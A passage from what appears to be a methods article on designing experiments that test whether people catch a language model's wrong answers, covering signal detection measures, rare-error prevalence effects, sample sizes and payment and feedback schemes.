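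Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between length and accuracy for QuALITY. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the shorter conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue that prior knowledge could hardly have helped participants with a story that nobody had time to finish. Participants also checked the assistant's claims by asking it for quotations and looking them up in the text. Their success doesn't imply that people can check a model's claims about law or medicine without a text to compare them with.

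### An experiment on law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants' own knowledge could be of little help. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the Lojban questions, participants had to pick out the grammatical sentence from one with its words scrambled.

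The questions came from a pool of 192, with 48 on each subject. Before the experiment, the researchers put every question directly to GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and recorded its answer. The model answered 36 of the 48 questions in each subject correctly. Each participant got three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly.

Participants first gave the probability that each option was correct. They then talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without looking anything up elsewhere, and gave their probabilities again. In the instructions, the researchers explained that the assistant was usually but not always right, and taught the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found helpful. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. The researchers also varied the bonus offer, but this made no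 significant difference.

Participants answered 55% of questions correctly before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so participants would have scored higher by always accepting its recorded answers than they did after talking to it. Chance would not easily explain the 4-point difference.

The 192 participants each made final judgments on four questions, for a total of 768. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages, so those marked "about" may be off by a few.

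| | Participant ended up right | Participant ended up wrong or undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's recorded answer was wrong | 72 | 120 | 192 |
| Model's recorded answer was correct | about 473 | about 103 | 576 |

Participants gained 72 right answers and lost about 103 by departing from the model's recorded answers. This net loss of about 31 explains why they scored four percentage points below the model. If participants saw the recorded answers, their catch rate would be 38% and their false alarm rate about 18%, for a d′ of about 0.6.

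### Why 20 of the 72 successes were not detections

Participants didn't see the recorded answers, though. They saw whatever GPT-3.5 wrote during the conversation, and its responses vary with the wording of the question and with chance. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations that ended in a right answer despite a wrong recorded one:

- In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation and did not openly contradict itself later.
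- In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer by combining pieces of information, or both.
- In 6, the participant learned nothing useful, even about the model's reliability.
- In 4, the participant had apparently entered the opposite of what she meant.
- One participant consulted an outside source and another already knew the answer.

In the 20 conversations where the model supported the right answer, participants accepted that answer and had no wrong one to reject. A participant's wording may have helped produce the better response, which would be a real benefit of talking to a model, but it wouldn't show that they can recognise an error.

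Without these 20 cases, the catch rate falls from 38% to 30% (52 of 172). It falls to 23% if only the 40 conversations with successful probing count as catches. Neither figure is exact, because Recchia and colleagues examined only the successful conversations. The model may also have supported the right answer in some of the 120 unsuccessful ones, and some participants may have noticed a contradiction but still chosen the wrong option.

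The false alarm rate has the same problem. Even when the recorded answer was correct, GPT-3.5's messages in the conversation may sometimes have supported the wrong option. Nobody separated out those conversations, so a participant who believed the messages would be counted among the 103 who ended up wrong or undecided, although she had accepted an error rather than rejected a correct answer.

Designers can avoid this by showing every participant a fixed response, as Recchia and colleagues did in their next study. If participants need to converse with the model, someone who doesn't know their final answers should read every transcript and record which option the model supported. The researchers can then score participants against what they actually saw.

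Reading arguments for both options had a less clear effect. Participants who read them moved less towards the model's recorded answer during the conversation and were right more often when that answer was wrong. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73% with them and 69% without). People who trust the model less will also do better on its errors, so this improvement alone doesn't show that the arguments helped participants tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

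### Experts and lay people

The same question can measure deference in one group and knowledge in another. Lay people have to rely on a model's answer about whether a court would admit a piece of hearsay, whereas a trial lawyer may know the rule. If lawyers catch more errors than lay people on such questions, that may be because they know more law, and they might be no better than anyone else at checking answers on unfamiliar topics.

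Whether it matters that participants already know the answers depends on the purpose of the study. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors would stop a wrong dose should test its own doctors on typical doses, because it doesn't matter whether they remember the right dose or work it out. But a researcher who wants to know whether expertise improves how well people evaluate answers needs questions that the experts can't answer from memory, such as questions from a neighbouring specialty. She should also measure separately how well experts and lay people answer the questions without the model's help.

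Even a group of lay people can include someone who knows too much. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants from each task for doing far better than the others without the model (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The researchers acknowledge that these exclusions create a selection effect and make it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. A designer can avoid this problem by setting a limit on prior knowledge and screening people with separate questions before the experiment.

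Recchia and colleagues caution that the strong bias towards the model's answers that they found in their later study may not extend to experts, who find the answers easier to evaluate. Results from lay people answering surgery questions are therefore a poor guide to how surgeons would respond.

### Why a handful of questions is not enough

Error-detection studies often have hundreds of participants but very few errors. In Recchia and colleagues' later study, 106 people judged 48 answers, only 12 of which were wrong. That makes 1,272 judgments of wrong answers. But two or three unusually subtle errors among the 12 would have noticeably lowered the catch rate, however many people took part.

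To see how much this matters, suppose the average catch rate is 40%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across wrong answers and 10 across people. In every row of the table, 300 participants each judge four wrong answers, giving 1,200 judgments.

| Different wrong answers in the experiment | Judgments of each | Margin of error for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | at least ±25 points |
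| 40 | 30 | about ±8 points |
| 200 | 6 | about ±4 points |

A researcher who treated all 1,200 judgments as independent would report a margin of about ±3 points in every row. If the whole study used only four wrong answers, that margin would be right for those four errors but far too narrow for the model's errors in general. Using more questions takes no more of participants' time, since each person still judges four wrong answers.

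The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the ones the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. She should first define that population, such as all factual questions a company's customers asked its chatbot in a month, and then draw from it at random. Bowman and colleagues drew their questions at random from MMLU and QuALITY, so their results support conclusions about those collections but not about everyday questions. They also had only four participants per task, which is too few to represent people in general.

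Results can differ widely between subjects, even within one collection of questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well 33 models' confidence separated their right MMLU answers from their wrong ones. One model had an AUC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49, no better than guessing, on natural science. People's judgments may vary more or less than this, but an experiment with questions from only one subject can't measure that variation.

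### Analysing people and questions together

A mixed-effects model is a statistical analysis that can account for differences between both participants and questions. A version for accept-or-reject judgments extends the signal detection formulas:

chance of rejection = Φ(d′ × x − c + participant + question)

x is +½ for a wrong answer and −½ for a correct one. The participant term is how much more or less readily that person rejects answers in general, and the question term is how much more or less often people reject any answer to that question. Without these two terms, the formula gives the catch rate for wrong answers and the false alarm rate for correct ones, as before. The analysis treats the participants and questions as samples from larger groups (random effects), so its margins of error reflect the limited number of each.

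The formula still assumes that d′ is the same for every participant and question. Some errors are much easier to spot than others, so the researcher should let d′ vary between questions and between participants (random slopes). Otherwise the margin of error for the average d′ will usually be too narrow. To compare two interfaces or two warnings, she adds one term for the difference in d′ and another for the difference in c.

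Recchia and colleagues used a related statistical model in their later study to analyse the probability that participants gave to the correct answer. On the scale of the analysis, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants. Some of the variation between questions must come from whether the language model's answer was right, which the analysis didn't include as a separate factor. Even so, adding questions would probably have improved precision more than adding participants.

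These analyses need enough data on each question. The experiment on law, surgery and Lojban spread 768 judgments over 192 questions, an average of four each. Several of the planned mixed-effects models failed to produce a stable result, so Recchia and colleagues also reported simpler models without terms for individual participants and questions. A designer can check in advance whether her analysis will work by simulating a few hundred datasets with plausible differences between people and questions, then running the planned model on each.

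If only a few suitable errors exist, the researcher can still compare two groups of participants on those errors. She should report the share of participants who caught each error and limit her conclusions to the questions she used.

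## Setting the share of wrong answers

In most error-detection experiments, wrong answers are far more common than a user of a good model would expect. Half of the answers were wrong in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Su and colleagues, and two thirds were wrong in the one by Nahar, Seo and colleagues. Dong and colleagues used a lower share. About a quarter of the ratings they analysed (312 of 1,272) involved planted errors.

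If half of the model's answers are wrong, the researcher gets as many judgments of wrong answers as of correct ones. As Recchia and colleagues point out, it also means that participants who always defer to the model score badly. But participants are told, or can discover, that the model is right only half the time.

There is no agreed figure for how often current models are wrong in everyday use, and one figure is unlikely to fit questions about both capital cities and tax law. An experimenter studying a particular use can estimate its error rate by checking a random sample of real answers. If 15 of 300 are wrong, the estimate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

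Some reviewers see mostly wrong answers because someone has filtered the answers first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sent people only the items on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of those 122 items (62%). An experiment in which half the answers are wrong suits that kind of reviewing, but not the work of someone who reads every reply a chatbot drafts.

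### The best threshold for a participant who wants to be right

Given how suspicious an answer makes her, a participant should reject it when accepting it has the higher expected cost (a miss is a wrong answer that she accepts):

P(wrong, given her suspicion) × cost of a miss > P(correct, given her suspicion) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is wrong depends on how common wrong answers are and on how often wrong answers arouse that much suspicion. The same holds for correct answers. Substituting these into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule for rejecting:

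likelihood ratio > [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a wrong answer arouses that amount of suspicion, divided by the probability that a correct answer does. P(correct) and P(wrong) are the shares of correct and wrong answers. With equal costs and half the answers wrong, the right-hand side is 1, so she should reject any answer that arouses a level of suspicion more common among wrong answers than correct ones. If one answer in twenty is wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so she should reject an answer only when that level of suspicion is at least 19 times as common among wrong answers as among correct ones.

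In the equal-variance version of signal detection theory, the best threshold c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′. The table applies this to a participant with a d′ of 1 and equal costs.

| Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio needed | Best c | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Judgments that are right | Right if she accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
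| One in two | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 50% |
| One in four | 3 | 1.10 | 27% | 5.5% | 78% | 75% |
| One in ten | 9 | 2.20 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 90% | 90% |
| One in twenty | 19 | 2.94 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 95% | 95% |

Her ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones is the same in every row, but the catch rate that makes her right most often falls from 69% to under 1%. When one answer in twenty is wrong, she is right 95% of the time if she accepts everything, and her suspicions are too unreliable to improve on that. If she kept the threshold that was best when half the answers were wrong, she would be right only 69% of the time. A low catch rate for rare errors therefore does not by itself show carelessness.

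Misses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful, though. Suppose one answer in twenty is wrong and a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. The right-hand side is then 19 × 1/19 = 1, so the best catch rate is again 69% and the best false alarm rate is again 31%. Out of 1,000 answers, she would catch about 35 of the 50 errors and reject about 293 of the 950 correct answers. Rejecting that many correct answers might be worthwhile for drug doses, if it only means looking up the dose, but it would be absurd for film recommendations.

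### People miss more targets when targets are rare

The formula describes an ideal participant. Most evidence on how real people behave comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in an image. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in the first experiments by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

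Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

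The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the hit and false alarm rates give a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which would mean the radiologists needed more suspicion in the clinic before reporting a cancer. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the laboratory. If only the threshold had changed, readers with a false alarm rate of 20% would have caught about 83% of the cancers instead of 70%. The lower d′ may not be due to the share of cancers, because the laboratory session also differed from the clinic in other ways.

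Across many experiments, making targets rare changes people's thresholds far more than their discrimination. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Thresholds were 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when about half of the images contained one. Discrimination differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The threshold shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

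People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of the images, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. A rating scale can record the doubts of participants who are merely cautious, but it may not detect these lapses because participants whose minds wandered may have no doubts.

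Some studies of medical images do not fit the general pattern. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rarer, possibly because its task was fairly easy. In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists became less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but doctors from other fields became more willing.

Studies of people who monitor reliable machines generally agree with the visual search results. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises reviews by Parasuraman and co-authors, in which operators check an automated system less as its failure rate drops. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar problem among programmers who supervise AI agents and grow distant from the code they have to review.

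Not all of this applies to reading a model's answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* separates older monitoring experiments, in which the signal appeared only briefly, from screening tasks, in which the image stays until the reader moves on. A model's answer also stays on the screen, so screening is the closer comparison. Even so, a reader has to search a long report to find a wrong figure but can judge a one-word answer without searching.

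### The little evidence from language models

Very few experiments have varied how often a language model is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) write in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the model's accuracy. They instructed GPT-4.5, an older model, to argue for answers they had assigned, so all its errors were planted.

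In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with the model. On the first four, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant's original answer and was wrong for about half the participants.

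When the model's fifth claim was false, participants rejected it 4% of the time (1 of 24) after a perfect record and 29% of the time (6 of 21) after a half-right one. The published percentages imply that they rejected true claims about 6% of the time after a perfect record (1 of 16) and 13% after a half-right one (3 of 23). Both kinds of rejection were more common after the half-right record, as one would expect if it lowered participants' threshold for rejecting a claim. But there were too few judgments to show whether their ability to tell true claims from false ones also changed.

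The model's record made no difference to another 128 students, who received no feedback. They sided with the model on the fifth question 90% of the time after an all-correct record, 88% after a half-correct one and 89% after an all-wrong one. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about, which helps to explain why they sided with the model so often.

Jones and colleagues then randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time the model argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident in. Among students who conversed with the model and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the model had always been right before, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

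These experiments show that a model's record can affect how many of its errors people catch. They don't show how people treat rare errors, because participants had only four conversations to form an opinion of the model, and no group saw a model that was wrong one time in twenty.

### What participants believe about the error rate

A participant can adjust her threshold only to the share of answers she believes are wrong. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues gave people false feedback that they had missed targets in images that contained none. People then became more willing to report a target and found more of the rare targets, although the real share of targets hadn't changed.

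The designer can tell participants what share of the answers is wrong. But if she says that exactly four of eight are wrong, participants can keep count, and someone who has already rejected four will accept the rest. It is better to say that each answer has a one in four chance of being wrong, and to draw the answers that way.

Vaguer statements can leave participants with very different beliefs about the model's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model with 75% accuracy was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". One reader might take this to mean 60% and another 95%. If both have a d′ of 1 and consider misses and false alarms equally bad, the best strategy given their beliefs would have the first catch 54% of errors and the second under 1%. Some of the variation between participants in such a study may therefore come from how they read the instructions.

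If the designer doesn't tell participants how accurate the model is, they start with their existing views of language models. Jones and colleagues found that trust was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed errors, though they had expected it to build up over the conversations.

Participants learn the error rate from feedback slowly when errors are rare. If each of 20 answers has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 36% of participants will see no wrong answers, so they can't tell this model from a perfect one.

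Without feedback, participants can judge a model's error rate only by how many answers seem wrong to them, which hides much of the difference between a good model and a bad one. Suppose they reject 40% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. They will reject 25% of all answers when half are wrong and 11.5% when one in twenty is, so a tenfold difference in the real error rate appears to be only about twofold. Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how often the model had said incorrect things. The average ratings for the half-wrong and all-wrong models were both 4.0 without feedback, but 4.6 and 5.6 with it.

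Feedback can determine which way the threshold moves. In the visual search studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift towards missing rare targets was larger when people received feedback after every image. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and began to put more items into a category when it became rare. Judging short answers one at a time resembles this sorting task, so participants who see few errors and get no feedback might start to reject more correct answers. Nobody appears to have tested this with language models.

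Practice questions also affect how many errors participants expect. Wolfe and colleagues found that a short run of frequent targets with feedback made people readier to report targets, even after the targets became rare again. Training participants on a practice set in which half the answers are wrong may therefore lower their threshold for reporting errors in the main experiment. The practice set should contain the same share of errors as the experiment. At the end, the designer should ask participants how many of the answers they think were wrong, since their estimates measure belief more directly than anything in the instructions.

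### Why results can't simply be reweighted

Researchers who run an experiment with half the answers wrong can estimate the results for a better model by multiplying the catch rate by that model's share of wrong answers and the false alarm rate by its share of correct ones. This estimate assumes that people would treat each answer the same way if errors were rare.

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this method. The researchers gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They had generated the passages with GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and edited them. Some passages named the wrong country. Participants then answered questions about what they had read. The researchers resampled the results so that the proportion of correct passages matched that of models with accuracies from 50% to 98%.

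Based on the simulation, Lee and colleagues suggest showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. Each participant had seen only one question, so nobody could learn how reliable the system was. The results may be a fair guide to someone's first encounter with an assistant, but they can't show how a person reads a wrong passage after months with an assistant that is right 98% of the time.

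Reweighting could be far off. Suppose half the answers in an experiment are wrong, and participants have a d′ of 1, catching 69% of wrong answers and rejecting 31% of correct ones. Applied to 1,000 answers with 50 errors, these rates predict about 328 rejections, nine in ten of them mistaken. Few offices would tolerate that many mistaken rejections. If reviewers with the same d′ became more reluctant to reject answers and rejected only 2% of correct ones, they would catch about 15% of the errors, or 7 of the 50 instead of 35.

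A measure of discrimination is safer than a catch rate for predicting how people will do when errors are rare, since the visual search studies found little change in discrimination when targets became rare. If half the answers in an experiment were wrong, the researcher can use its ROC curve to report the catch rate at several false alarm rates. With a d′ of 1, participants would catch 39% of errors at a false alarm rate of 10%, 26% at 5% and 15% at 2%. Readers can then pick the false alarm rate that would be acceptable in their own workplace. These estimates assume that people read as attentively when errors are rare, and will be too high if people check less or let their minds wander.

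### How many wrong answers the experiment needs

Experiments with realistic error rates need many judgments. Suppose 200 participants judge 20 answers each, for a total of 4,000 judgments, and catch 40% of the wrong answers.

| Share of wrong answers | Judgments of wrong answers | Wrong answers per person, on average | People who see none, if drawn at random | Margin of error for the catch rate |
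|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 10 | almost nobody | ±2 points |
| 25% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.3% | ±3 points |
| 10% | 400 | 2 | 12% | ±5 points |
| 5% | 200 | 1 | 36% | ±7 points |
| 1% | 40 | 0.2 | 82% | ±15 points |

The margins are calculated as if all judgments were independent, so the real margins would be wider. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the researcher would need 2,000 participants instead of 200 to get 2,000 judgments of wrong answers.

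At 5%, she also can't usefully measure any one person's discrimination. Each person's AUC would depend entirely on how they rated a single wrong answer. Their catch rate would be either 0% or 100%, so d′ would need a correction. Caruso and colleagues' correction replaces 0% with 1/(2N) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of wrong answers. When N is 1, both become 50%, so a participant who caught the error would get the same corrected catch rate as one who missed it. The researcher has to analyse all participants together, for example with the mixed-effects model described earlier.

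Adding planted errors to a rare-error experiment to get more data can change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), participants looked for rare letters, and the researchers inserted extra trials with a known target and feedback. People missed fewer rare letters, but the benefit was largely limited to letters that often appeared in the extra trials. If a designer adds many wrong dates to a set of answers, participants may start checking dates but check names no more carefully than before.

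Testing two shares of wrong answers in one experiment shows whether people's threshold for calling an answer wrong changes. The designer could prepare 40 wrong answers, along with correct answers to the same questions. In the half-wrong group, 40 people would each judge 20 answers, 10 of them wrong. In the rare-error group, 200 people would each judge 20 answers, 2 of them wrong. Each group would produce 400 judgments of the same 40 errors. If people gave graded ratings, the designer could compare AUCs as well as catch rates. She would calculate each AUC from the group's pooled ratings, because two wrong answers per person are too few for individual AUCs. If the AUCs are similar and only the threshold differs, she has better grounds for estimating what would happen when 5% of answers are wrong.

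A cheaper option is to measure one late error per person. Each of 250 participants judges 20 answers, only one of which is wrong. The wrong answer appears at a random position among the last five, so participants have time to get used to a reliable model before they see it. The share of participants who catch the error would have a margin of about ±6 percentage points, and it would describe people who have only recently started using the model. The designer should vary which question has the wrong answer across participants.

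The approach of Evans and colleagues is probably the most realistic for people who review a model's answers as part of their job. An employer could slip known errors into the normal workload too rarely for reviewers to notice, and pool the results across reviewers. The 14 radiologists saw about eight test cases each over nine months, and none reported recognising one as out of place. Because there were only 50 cancers, each read once in the clinic, the 30% miss rate has a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points. The radiologists had agreed in advance to take part, and the researchers blocked the test cases from entering official records. An employer would need similar safeguards to keep planted errors that reviewers miss from reaching customers.

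## Paying for accuracy and giving feedback

Suppose an experimenter pays each participant $4 to judge 20 answers, regardless of accuracy. A participant who checks every answer carefully takes 40 minutes and earns $6 an hour, while one who accepts everything finishes in five minutes and earns $48 an hour. The experimenter can't tell whether the second participant was unable to find the errors or unwilling to spend another 35 minutes looking. So with flat pay, a low catch rate may reflect participants' effort more than their ability.

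Flat pay is still common. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, who do short paid jobs on online platforms. Of these studies, 52 included a bonus, usually for accuracy. The review reports that 41 mentioned only base pay, but its other counts imply 36, because five of the 41 seem to have mentioned only a bonus. Only 12 of the 97 discussed how pay might have affected the results.

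### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI system's advice by weighing the effort against the reward. This is earlier work, and the AI was a simulated maze solver rather than a language model. For someone who would otherwise accept the advice, and who never rejects correct advice after checking it, the reward is simple to calculate:

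expected gain from checking = share of wrong answers × chance that checking reveals the error × bonus

In the experiment on pay, 114 people had to find the true exit of large mazes with four possible exits. The AI suggested an exit and was right about four times in five. Each participant earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. Half the participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

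People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was fifty times as large. The estimated effect was 0.93, apparently in log-odds, which would lower an over-reliance rate of 50% to about 28%. Highlighting the path, which made errors easier to see, had a larger effect, 2.47 on the same scale.

If one suggestion in five is wrong and checking always reveals the error, checking earns a participant an average of 10 cents per maze at the high bonus and 0.2 cents at the low one. Vasconcelos and colleagues usually paid a base of $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, the high bonus would justify 30 seconds of checking per maze and the low bonus less than one second. But people also check for reasons other than money, and a few participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

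The bonus may have a smaller effect in other experiments, because these participants had experienced both amounts, and 50 cents may have seemed generous and one cent insulting by comparison. The test also included only wrong suggestions, so it does not show whether the higher bonus led people to reject more correct ones. This probably matters little for mazes, because anyone who traces the path can see whether it works. But someone who thinks harder about a model's claim on tax law may only become more doubtful of all the model's claims.

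In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money people would give up to save effort. They offered 76 people a choice between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving one with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The second offer started at 50 credits and rose or fell according to the participant's choices. On medium-sized mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (about two cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions such as "left, up, right". A designer could use the same procedure in a pilot study to estimate how much money participants would give up to avoid checking, and set the bonus above that amount.

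### A bonus and feedback together

The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested a bonus in an experiment with a language model. Participants solved seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

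Participants typed their own answers and could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, now an older model. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification, so all the errors were planted and about half of its answers were wrong.

Study 1 was a laboratory experiment with 359 people, 238 of whom had the assistant. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, which gives a catch rate of 20.2%, a false alarm rate of 7.3% and a d′ of about 0.62. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it, whether or not they consulted it, solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

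These rates cover only the questions on which participants asked for help. Those who spotted the trick in a puzzle may not have asked, so the catch rate might have been higher if everyone had seen the assistant's answer. A designer who wants a catch rate for all participants has to show everyone the answer. If consulting the model is optional, she should report how often participants consulted it.

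After a second study with a time limit, Shaw and Nave tested a bonus and feedback on 450 people online. One group of 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither. The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated from the pooled percentages.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
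|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct answers rejected (false alarm rate) | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| c | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Right answers without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With the bonus and feedback, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious. They still accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers.

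It is less clear that they became better at evaluating the assistant. Each participant also answered one question without it, and accuracy on those questions rose by 21.8 points, nearly as much as the catch rate (22.3 points). Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will reject "10 cents" without checking the assistant's reasoning. Participants who consulted the assistant once or never also improved, from 44.7% to 64.6%. Much of the gain in the catch rate may therefore come from people solving more puzzles themselves. That is useful when people can solve the problem, but the result doesn't show that a bonus would help them judge answers to questions beyond their knowledge.

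### Separating the bonus from the feedback

Shaw and Nave's experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money, because everyone who got the bonus also got feedback. The bonus gave participants a reason to think harder, but even if 20 cents didn't motivate them, the feedback could teach them that the obvious answers were wrong and that the assistant often made mistakes. Jones and colleagues' experiments, in which a model's record affected students only when they received feedback, suggest that feedback can have a large effect.

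A designer can separate the effects of a bonus and feedback by using four groups, which receive the bonus, the feedback, both or neither. She can use data from all the participants to estimate the average effect of each. To estimate with the same precision how much feedback changes the effect of the bonus, she needs about four times as many participants.

A cheaper comparison uses only the first question, which participants answer before receiving any feedback. A difference between the groups on that question must come from the bonus, the expectation of feedback, or chance. But in Shaw and Nave's study, only about 50 people in each group would have consulted a wrong assistant on their first question, so the difference between the two catch rates would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

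Whether to give feedback depends on the setting. A programmer who accepts faulty code may see it fail within minutes, but someone who accepts a wrong date in a history essay may never find out. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) point out in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that participants who receive feedback keep learning about the underlying rates. Each trial teaches them little, so a researcher who wants to study people with settled beliefs needs many trials. A catch rate averaged across all trials would combine people's first impressions with what they learned later, so early and late trials are worth reporting separately.

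Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during practice, so that participants' opinion of the AI would not keep changing during the main task. This is a reasonable compromise if the practice questions contain the same share of errors as the main task.

### A bonus that did not depend on participants' own answers

In their experiment on law, surgery and Lojban, Recchia and colleagues found that telling people about a bonus made no significant difference. But the bonus was unusual because it depended on how well GPT-3.5 answered questions when imitating the participant. For each of 72 new questions, the researchers showed the model a participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's way of questioning. The model normally scored 75% on these questions, and a participant earned £6 if the imitation raised its score by at least ten percentage points. Nobody earned the bonus,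 although one participant's conversations led to a score of 84.9%.

All 192 participants were eligible for the bonus, but the researchers told only half of them about it. The comparison shows the effect of knowing about this offer. It provides little evidence about the effect of paying people for their own accuracy, because a participant could have judged all four questions correctly and earned nothing extra. Participants also could not tell while they worked whether a model could learn from their questions.

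A bonus also had limited room to increase effort. Everyone received £18.16 for a roughly one-hour session, and the researchers replaced people who averaged less than two minutes per question, who may have been the least willing to try. Each group faced only about 96 questions on which the model's recorded answer was wrong. At the catch rates in that study, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, so the researchers could have missed a useful improvement.

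### How much different payment rules reward reading

Paying participants for accuracy gives them little reason to read the answers when errors are rare. Suppose a participant judges 20 answers, one of which is wrong, and earns 10 cents for each correct verdict. She gets $1.90 for accepting every answer unread and $2.00 for judging them all correctly, so reading earns her at most 10 cents more. Raising that difference to $1 would mean paying $1 per correct verdict, and she could then earn $19 without reading anything.

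In economics, *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) shows that an expert's incentive to gather information depends only on how much more she earns if she learns the truth than if she has no information. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) likewise calculates the incentive to consult a chart as the expected pay with the chart minus the expected pay without it.

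Some more elaborate rules in Kaur and colleagues' review would also reward participants for accepting every answer if only 5% of answers were wrong. One study paid a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%, which a participant could earn at that error rate by accepting everything. Another paid 5 cents for each correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. At a 5% error rate, accepting everything would earn an average of 4.65 cents per answer, or 93% of the maximum.

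When participants state probabilities, researchers can pay them with a quadratic scoring rule, also called the Brier rule:

score = 1 − (stated probability that the answer is correct − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If a participant believes the answer is correct with probability p and states q, her expected score is 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so she does best by stating what she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

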